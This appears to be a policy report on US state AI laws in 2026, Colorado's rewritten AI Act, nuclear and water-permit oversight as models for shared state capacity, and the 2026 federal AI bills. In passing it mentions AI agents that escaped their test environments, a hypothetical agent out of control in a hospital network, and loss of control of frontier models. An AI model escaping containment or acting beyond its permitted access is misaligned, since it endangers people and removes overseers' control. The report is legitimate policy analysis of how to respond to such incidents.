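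### Fewer states passed AI laws in 2026

Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted the AI laws that states had passed by 1 July in each year.

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that passed an AI law | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws passed | 121 | 109 |
| Average per state that passed any | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The number of states passing laws fell by about a quarter, while the number of laws fell by a tenth. The remaining states therefore passed slightly more laws on average, which one would not expect if all states were cutting back together.

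Part of the drop reflects when legislatures meet. Those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten missing states. Ten of the 21 states with no new AI law were also still in session on 1 July, and one of them, California, has passed several since. Even if all ten passed one, the total would reach only 39 states, compared with 46 for the whole of 2025.

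Federal pressure might explain some of the rest. President Trump's December 2025 order threatened broadband money, and states with no new AI law had an average of $921 million at stake, against $742 million for states with new laws. However, counting California among the states with new laws narrows the gap to $874 million against $780 million. (Brennen's article swaps these last two figures, as the group sizes show.) Texas, which had no regular session, had about $3.3 billion at stake. Without Texas, the states with no new law would average about $745 million, less than the $780 million for the others.

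Party control doesn't explain much either. By July, 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The topics of the new laws are better evidence of federal influence. The order said federal officials should leave state laws on child safety and data centres alone, and states were active in both areas. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration had attacked, almost disappeared. Brennen thinks the order may have shaped these choices but expects that child safety and data centres would have drawn attention anyway.

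The number of laws passed doesn't show whether protection got weaker. A narrow ban on one kind of app counts as much as the Illinois audit law, and a state that passed a good law in 2025 may have had nothing urgent to add in 2026.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado weakened a major AI law, so it is the case most likely to look like a race. The state's 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or health care. Companies had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

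The law never took effect. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, and its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks after xAI sued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature passed a replacement on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later.

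The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies will still have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them, explain bad outcomes, let people correct errors and offer meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it further (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

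Federal pressure can't have started the retreat, which began well before the December 2025 order. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that legislators had been trying to amend the law for two years and three sessions. Pressure may have helped the 2026 attempt succeed where earlier ones had failed. But the court's order also made amending the law less urgent, because with enforcement blocked, companies no longer faced the 30 June deadline in the same way. If Colorado hoped to satisfy the federal government, it didn't entirely succeed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law.

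Industry opposition is a more likely starting point. Lowenstein Sandler describes significant criticism from companies. CBS News (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had come to see the original as "pretty aggressive". Lobbyists, businesses with real difficulties, or both may have persuaded him. The replacement had broad support from both parties.

A staff shortage probably made delay more attractive, since the attorney general's office was still looking for a technologist in mid-2025. The shortage explains the rewriting of the law less well, because the new law still leaves the office to write rules and enforce them alone. The office scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for 26 October 2026 (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

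Competition between states is the explanation with the weakest support. A company making decisions about Coloradans could not have escaped the Act by moving its headquarters to Utah, although it could have put new jobs there. Showing a race would require evidence that legislators acted because a rival state was laxer or because particular investments were about to leave. The sequence of events fits a dispute within Colorado that federal pressure may have helped to end.

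### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, and most of the records that could test them already exist in state files.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A state weakens its rules after a rival does, but doesn't tighten them when the rival does | Dates of amendments, tax offers, companies' shortlists of sites |
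| Federal pressure | Bills on topics the order targets fail more often than before, while bills on exempt topics don't | Bill histories before and after December 2025 |
| Lobbying | Amendments match what companies asked for, even where they have nothing to invest | Lobbying disclosures, testimony, successive drafts |
| Lack of staff | Agencies ask for delays or narrower duties, and stop asking once they can hire | Cost estimates, vacancies, budget requests |

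The effect of federal pressure can be estimated by comparing bills on topics the order targets with bills on topics it exempts. Suppose the share of bills that passed fell from 10% to 4% for targeted topics and from 10% to 8% for exempt ones. The 2-point drop common to both could reflect a shorter session or an election year. The order might account for the other 4 points, provided nothing else turned legislators against the targeted topics at the same time.

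Lobbying and competition are harder to separate, because a threat to build elsewhere is both. An investigator could check whether the company made the same demands in states where it had no plans to build. If it did, and those states gave way just as often, the prospect of investment probably wasn't why they gave way. Shortlists of sites are usually confidential, so a state auditor could more easily do this than an outside researcher.

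### Strict laws, weak enforcement

A state can also compete without changing its law, by enforcing it less strictly. If officials leave a complaint unread, accept a vague answer or keep a post vacant, companies learn that the state is easy to deal with. The race Konisky and Woods found was in the enforcement of federal laws that applied to every state.

In the 1990s the federal EPA sued Smithfield Foods, the East Coast's largest pork producer, after hog waste washed down Virginia's Pagan River. The agency accused the state's governor of lax enforcement of national water pollution laws, according to The American Prospect's *States Can* (2001). States can differ widely even when they apply the same statute. A 1996 federal audit found that state water permits allowed some facilities more than ten times as much pollution as others of similar size.

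Counting bills or comparing clauses would not reveal weak AI enforcement. Even where enforcement was weak, a race to weaken the rules would be hard to distinguish from a staff shortage or a state's promise not to enforce its law in return for federal money. A reviewer should first ask for any such agreement, since a signed document is easier to find than evidence of a state's motive.

The next step is to compare how the state treats different companies. Suppose an office investigates 12 of every 100 complaints against AI companies with no investment in the state, but only 3 of every 100 against companies that have built data centres there. A shortage of staff should reduce both figures, so the gap suggests favouritism. However, the complaints against the second group might be weaker, so someone from outside the state should read a random sample from each group. Small states will have too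 few cases in a single year and would need to combine several years of records.

Hiring more staff would provide another test. If the office hires two engineers and begins investigating companies of all kinds, including major local investors, it probably lacked technical capacity before. If the engineers recommend a case against a major local investor and their managers keep postponing it, a lack of technical capacity is unlikely to explain the delay.

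## Helping weaker states, reviewing results and taking duties back

Two engineers may be all the help a state office needs to start investigating. But if its managers keep postponing the engineers' case, the state needs an outside reviewer, and perhaps someone else to do the job. Older fields of regulation have ways to provide help, outside review and a replacement regulator. For AI, the states have begun to share help but have no system of outside review.

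### Sharing and borrowing experts

States can pool or borrow technical capacity in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides how the experts spend their time.

| Arrangement | Who controls it | What it needs in law | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team shared by several states | A board of the member agencies | A contract, and power to share confidential reports | All members need it at once, or a large one leaves |
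| Interstate compact | A commission set up by the members' legislatures | The same statute in each state, sometimes with Congress's consent | It takes years to pass and is hard to amend |
| Joint cases by attorneys general | Each attorney general, for their own case | Existing state powers, and a deal to keep shared evidence confidential | Members settle separately, or none has an engineer |
| Help from CAISI | The Commerce Department | Nothing for informal advice, but a statute to make help a right | Washington changes its priorities |
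| Loaned staff | The host directs the work, but the lender can end the loan | A written agreement on pay, liability and secrecy | The lender recalls them in an emergency |

A team shared by the states would be far cheaper than fifty separate ones, but small states need some protection against larger ones. If California pays most of the bill, its cases may always come first. The states' contract could reserve some of the team's hours for each state and rank emergencies by danger instead of by how much each state pays.

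A compact is a contract between states that each legislature enacts in the same words. The Constitution requires Congress to approve compacts, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has applied this only to compacts that increase state power at the federal government's expense. An agreement to share evaluators probably wouldn't need approval, while one that let states jointly license models might. A compact also needs a rule on withdrawal. In 2023 the Supreme Court let New Jersey quit a commission it had shared with New York since 1953, because their compact had no such rule.

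The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and all fifty states have joined, could already help in an AI emergency. A governor who has declared an emergency can borrow staff from other states, and the compact settles in advance who pays them and who is liable for their mistakes. Delaware could use it to borrow an engineer from California while an AI agent was out of control in a hospital's network. It couldn't do so for a routine investigation, because there would be no emergency to declare.

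Attorneys general can start soonest, since each already has the power to sue. In a joint case, one office can lead on documents while another finds the expert witness, and a small state can contribute complaints. But at least one office has to supply engineering expertise, or the group has to pay for it.

CAISI has the most relevant skills but very little staff time to spare. Its current appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). At the illustrative $250,000 per specialist, that would pay for 60 people, so lending one to every state would leave ten to test models for the whole country. It could more easily lend a few people at a time. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal employee can work for a state for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The state should have the visitor train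 a permanent employee so that it doesn't lose the expertise when the loan ends.

### What exists for AI

In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, started an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The task force aims to spot emerging problems and agree on basic safeguards for developers. State lawyers can use it to reach company engineers when writing guidance. But it has no power to demand records, and a state that is suing OpenAI could not realistically ask OpenAI's staff to explain the evidence.

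In April 2025 California's privacy agency and attorney general formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators with the attorneys general of six other states. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later that year. Members share expertise and coordinate investigations, but each applies its own law. In September 2025 three members, California, Colorado and Connecticut, jointly contacted businesses that seemed to ignore a browser setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data. Delaware is also a member, so its attorney general's office can already ask colleagues in other states for technical help.

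Attorneys general also cooperate case by case, as in the eight coordinated suits against OpenAI. They agree most easily on defending their own powers. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. However, a joint investigation could occupy several people for a year, while a joint objection takes each office a few hours.

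None of these groups gives a small state a team of on-call engineers, and none can check whether a member is doing its job. The best model for that comes from nuclear regulation.

### How states take over nuclear materials

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear power plants itself, but since 1959 federal law has let it sign agreements that give states the regulation of most radioactive materials used in hospitals, industry and research. Forty states had signed such agreements by the end of 2025. Once an agreement takes effect, the NRC gives up that authority, and the state issues licences, inspects sites and enforces its own rules.

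A state's governor must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to transfer licences to the state. Before transferring any, the NRC reviews the state's laws, staff and procedures to judge whether its programme is "adequate" to protect health and safety and "compatible" with the NRC's own. It also publishes the proposed agreement for comment. Indiana reached that stage in May 2026, when the NRC proposed to transfer 213 licences at Governor Mike Braun's request, according to PolicyRisk's *Indiana Grabs Nuclear Safety Reins from Feds* (2026).

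States can also take on the work one part at a time. Wyoming has regulated uranium recovery under an agreement with the NRC since 2018. In 2026 the NRC reviewed the state's programme for one more category, material left over from processing other minerals. It found the programme adequate and compatible and agreed to transfer the one licence involved (Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Announces Opportunity to Request Hearing for Duane Arnold Energy Center*). An AI agreement could let a state start with consumer complaints and add incident triage later.

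Training continues after the handover. In March 2026 the NRC ran two courses with places for state staff, one in Tennessee on licensing and one in Texas on the radioactive tools that drillers lower into wells. Inspectors from different states learn the same methods and get to know people they can phone.

Every few years a team visits the state to see how well the programme works. The reviewers look at staffing and training, the inspection backlog, the quality of inspections and licences, and the response to incidents and allegations. They read files and accompany inspectors on visits. In the 2025 fiscal year, 57 people carried out ten reviews, 21 from states with agreements and 36 from the NRC, according to slides by Adelaide Giantelli, who heads the NRC branch responsible for the programme. State reviewers know what it is like to do the job on a small budget, and they bring ideas back to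 their own states. They might also go easy on colleagues who will review them later, which is a good reason to include federal staff.

A board of senior NRC managers makes the final decision. If it finds problems, it can order closer monitoring or heightened oversight, in which the state writes an improvement plan and reports on it in regular calls. Probation is more serious and public. The NRC can also suspend or end the agreement after giving notice and the chance of a hearing. In an emergency, it can temporarily suspend part of the agreement without notice or a hearing. A governor can also hand the work back, as Idaho did in 1991.

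### Mississippi on probation

The NRC put Mississippi on probation in September 2022 and ended it in November 2023, according to the NRC's *Enhanced Oversight Status Chart* (2024). The state then moved down to heightened oversight, with another review due in March 2025. Mississippi kept its licences throughout, so probation put public pressure on the state without forcing hospitals and companies to change regulator while it recovered.

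By August 2025 Mississippi's officials were advising other states on how to recover, in slides published by the Organization of Agreement States (2025). They recommended involving the whole staff, documenting the work, and building trust with the NRC and other states' programmes. But they warned that Mississippi was "not out of the Woods Yet" and that funding, new technology or the departure of one key person in licensing or inspection could set the programme back. A new AI office with two specialists would be at least as vulnerable to losing one person, since it would lack the programme's decades of established methods.

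Richer states have had trouble too. The NRC's chart also lists New York and Washington, along with Arkansas, as needing oversight calls. Washington's calls began in September 2022, and in August 2025 the director of its radiation office gave a conference talk about heightened oversight. An assessor shouldn't assume that a wealthy state with a large technology industry will run a good AI office.

Mississippi's recovery suggests that graduated pressure and help can work, but no one can know how the state would have done without them. The NRC also has advantages that no AI agency has. It still licenses materials directly in states without agreements, so it has inspectors who could take over a state's programme. It also recovers nearly all its costs from the companies and hospitals it regulates, and its fees are often higher than a state's. Companies and hospitals regulated by a state therefore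 have a reason to press it to keep its programme in order.

Some parts of the nuclear system would not suit AI. In March 2026 the NRC proposed longer gaps between reviews for states with good records. It is also moving most mid-cycle meetings online and keeping in-person ones for programmes with serious problems. These savings are sensible when the equipment changes slowly, but a good AI review from 2024 would be little evidence that a state could handle the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026.

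### Why the EPA's threat is weak

The EPA can also take work back from a state that runs its own permit programme under the Clean Water Act, as nearly every state now does. If the EPA finds after a public hearing that a state isn't following the Act, it must give the state up to 90 days to correct the problem. If the state doesn't, the EPA must withdraw its approval and run the programme itself.

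The EPA has not taken a whole permit programme away from an unwilling state, although environmental groups have petitioned many times for it to do so. Some petitions have led the agency to investigate and the state to agree to changes, but states have little reason to fear losing the programme.

The main reason is that withdrawal would burden the EPA as well as the state. The agency would take over thousands of permits with no new money and few staff who know the local rivers. The state's politicians and members of Congress would probably object, and companies would worry about their permits during the changeover. The EPA would also have to take on a large part of the programme at once, even if the state had failed in only one area, such as pig farms.

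Suppose a state saves $1 million a year by leaving inspectors' jobs vacant, and values keeping its programme at $20 million. The threat of withdrawal gives it a financial reason to fill the jobs only if it thinks the vacancies raise its annual chance of losing the programme by more than 5 percentage points. After half a century without a forced withdrawal, officials can reasonably think the risk is much lower. A smaller penalty can have more effect if it is more likely. If the vacancies brought a 60% chance of a public probation that cost the state $2 million in embarrassment and extra work, the expected cost would be $1.2 million, more than the state saves by not hiring.

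The NRC seldom uses its strongest power either, but it has the advantage of several lesser steps it can take first. The EPA does have some smaller tools. It can object to a single permit or sue a polluter itself, as it did with Smithfield Foods in Virginia. A federal AI agency would need the same power to take over a single case. It would also need enough staff to do so, since a state can ignore a threat that the agency doesn't have the people to carry out.

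In 2020 the EPA let Florida take over permits for filling in wetlands under the Clean Water Act. A federal court cancelled the approval in February 2024, and the work abruptly went back to the Army Corps of Engineers. Applicants with unfinished state applications were unsure what to do next. An agreement that gives a state oversight of AI should settle in advance what happens to open cases if that authority is taken back.

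### The federal bills of 2026

Before the federal government can take back AI oversight, a federal law must assign the duty to someone. Members of Congress published several proposals in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

| Design | State laws on frontier safety | Role left for states | Federal resources |
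|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Suspended for three years where they target model development | Receive reports and enforce the federal rules | $100 million a year authorised for CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Blocked on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | The same, but federal cases take priority | A new office with no authorised budget |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Allowed to go beyond a federal minimum | Add stronger protections | Not in the sponsors' announcement |

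### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would turn much of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules, with a 15-day deadline for most incident reports. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. For three years, states could not enforce their own laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. They could still enforce laws on how people use AI and general laws such as those on consumer protection.

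Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the states' current floor into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). He is mostly right about frontier models, because most of the safety duties in the three state laws fall on developers. A California law also makes developers of all sizes summarise their training data, and the draft would replace that law with duties for frontier developers only.

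The draft would give some help to states that can't do the work themselves. The federal attorney general could enforce the rules in every state. CAISI's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Trahan's office describes the arrangement as cooperative federalism like that of the Clean Air Act. Under that Act, the EPA reviews states' plans, gives states grants and can impose a federal plan if a state's plan isn't good enough, but the sponsors' summaries of the draft include no readiness test or funding for state attorneys general.

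The three-year limit could create another unplanned handover. If Congress let the preemption expire without passing anything else, the suspended state laws would presumably come back into force. By then the states' specialists might have left for other jobs. If the draft became law in 2026, the preemption would expire in about 2029, the year CAISI's authorised funding would run out. A better draft would require a review of each state's staff and budget a year before the preemption expires.

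### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Its definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law.

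The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Every state would benefit from this power, including those that could not have exercised a similar power themselves.

Federal enforcement would take priority over state enforcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a state attorney general who opted in sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. States could not sue a company over violations already covered by an open federal case. If a state had sued first, the federal case would put the state's case on hold until the federal case closed, and the state could then continue if there had been no binding decision on the merits. This would prevent duplicate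 trials, but a strong state team could spend a year preparing a case and then have a federal administration settle it for a small sum.

The opt-in applies only to attorneys general. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's AI office would have to get reports from their state's attorney general, if federal rules allowed the sharing. This adds a step in an emergency, and an attorney general's office with no engineer might not recognise an urgent report. Congress could fix this by letting each state choose which office receives reports, provided that office has someone qualified to read them.

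In return, the bill would ban states from imposing their own rules in the three areas it covers. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this targets, and gives no expiry date for the ban. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for children and states' rules on their own use of AI. California's proposed power to order shutdowns isn't on the list of blocked subjects, so it might survive.

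The new federal office looks weaker than CAISI would have been under the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and omits the June draft's $100 million a year and special hiring powers. The post also notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had recently left CAISI. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

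The bill could therefore take duties away from states that are carrying them out and give them to a federal office that isn't ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the preemption applied from the first day, there could be six months in which no government was entitled to an incident report. A similar gap would open if a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in place. A single sentence in the bill could prevent both gaps by suspending a state duty only while an equivalent federal duty is in force and a federal office is carrying it out.

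On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). If the new text makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, Illinois could keep its audits and California could go ahead with baseline standards. A weak federal office would then do less damage, but states with little technical capacity would still need that office to be effective.

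### A federal floor

In September the Senate was considering a different bargain, a draft bill that would override state AI laws. Negotiators wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set binding standards and require independent audits, but to let states add to them. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, so support for federal minimum standards isn't confined to one side of politics.

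The SAFE AI Act follows that approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

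A floor is the best of these designs for a country whose states differ in capacity, because it doesn't make everyone wait for the federal office. California's engineers could keep working, and a state with no engineers would still have the federal minimum. But a floor wouldn't by itself make weak states better at enforcement, so the federal office should enforce it in each state until that state applies to take over and passes a test.

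Developers would object that a federal minimum standard doesn't give them one national rule. Complying with several laws could become much harder if states added conflicting technical standards. Congress could limit this problem by requiring states to accept federal forms and definitions while still letting them demand stronger protections.

### An agreement states could use now

Several states could sign an agreement on help and review without waiting for Congress, with a joint team as the backstop. If Congress later created a suitable federal office, that office could take over the team's role. The terms below cover incident triage, which needs the most expertise. California and Illinois would first have to change their laws so they could share confidential reports with the team.

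A state would join by showing that it had:

- a legal right to get reports and records from developers;
- two named people who had completed the team's training and could cover for each other;
- money for both posts for two years;
- the same incident definition and reporting form as the other members;
- a pass in an unannounced exercise.

A state that couldn't yet meet these conditions could still join as an associate. The joint team would handle its reports from the start, and the state would provide one contact who knew its hospitals, utilities and emergency services.

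Each year, members would publish how long reports waited for a qualified reader, how often officials warned people who might be exposed, how many promised fixes they checked, and how long any specialist post was vacant. Small states would get so few reports that one badly handled case could skew their results, so each should also run two exercises a year. Every second year, a review team would read the state's files and talk to its staff. Three reviewers could come from other states and two from a university or CAISI, and none should have worked for a developer in the past year.

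Help should arrive early, and losing the work should take more than one mistake.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A specialist post is vacant for 60 days | The joint team lends someone while the state recruits |
| An urgent report waits more than two hours for a qualified reader | The joint team covers nights and weekends for 90 days |
| The state fails an exercise | A mentor from another state helps it prepare for a retest within three months |
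| The state fails two of its last three exercises | The joint team takes over triage |
| The state has nobody qualified on duty and can't say when it will | The joint team takes over immediately, with a review within 30 days |
| The state cuts the budget for the work or promises not to enforce its law | Members meet within two weeks and publish their decision |

These thresholds will misclassify some offices. Suppose a competent office passes 90% of exercises and a weak one passes half. The competent office would be given a mentor it didn't need after 10% of its exercises, which does little harm. It would fail at least two out of three exercises only 2.8% of the time, while the weak office would do so 50% of the time. Members could catch more weak offices by running more exercises and raising the pass mark, but this would take more staff time.

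The joint team needs money set aside for takeovers, or its threat to step in will be as weak as the EPA's. If ten small states each paid $50,000 a year into a reserve, that would cover two specialists at $250,000 each. They could probably run triage for one or two members at a time, since serious incidents are rare. If five members failed at once, the team would have to borrow staff or ask a large state for help.

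A takeover would cover only the technical work. The state's emergency services would still respond locally, and its attorney general would still decide whether to sue. The attorney general could appoint a lawyer from another state to help, but nobody could force the attorney general to bring a case. If the attorney general refused, the members would publish the technical findings, with trade secrets removed, and share the evidence with other states that also have a claim against the developer. Under a federal floor, the U.S. attorney general could also sue, which would be a better remedy.

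The state would get the work back after passing the entry test again and keeping both posts filled for six months. The team would hand over every open case in writing, including the next deadline and the name of the developer's engineer. Developers should use the same reporting address throughout, and the team should receive a copy of every report from the first day, so that it can take over at short notice, even on a Friday night, without developers having to change how they report.
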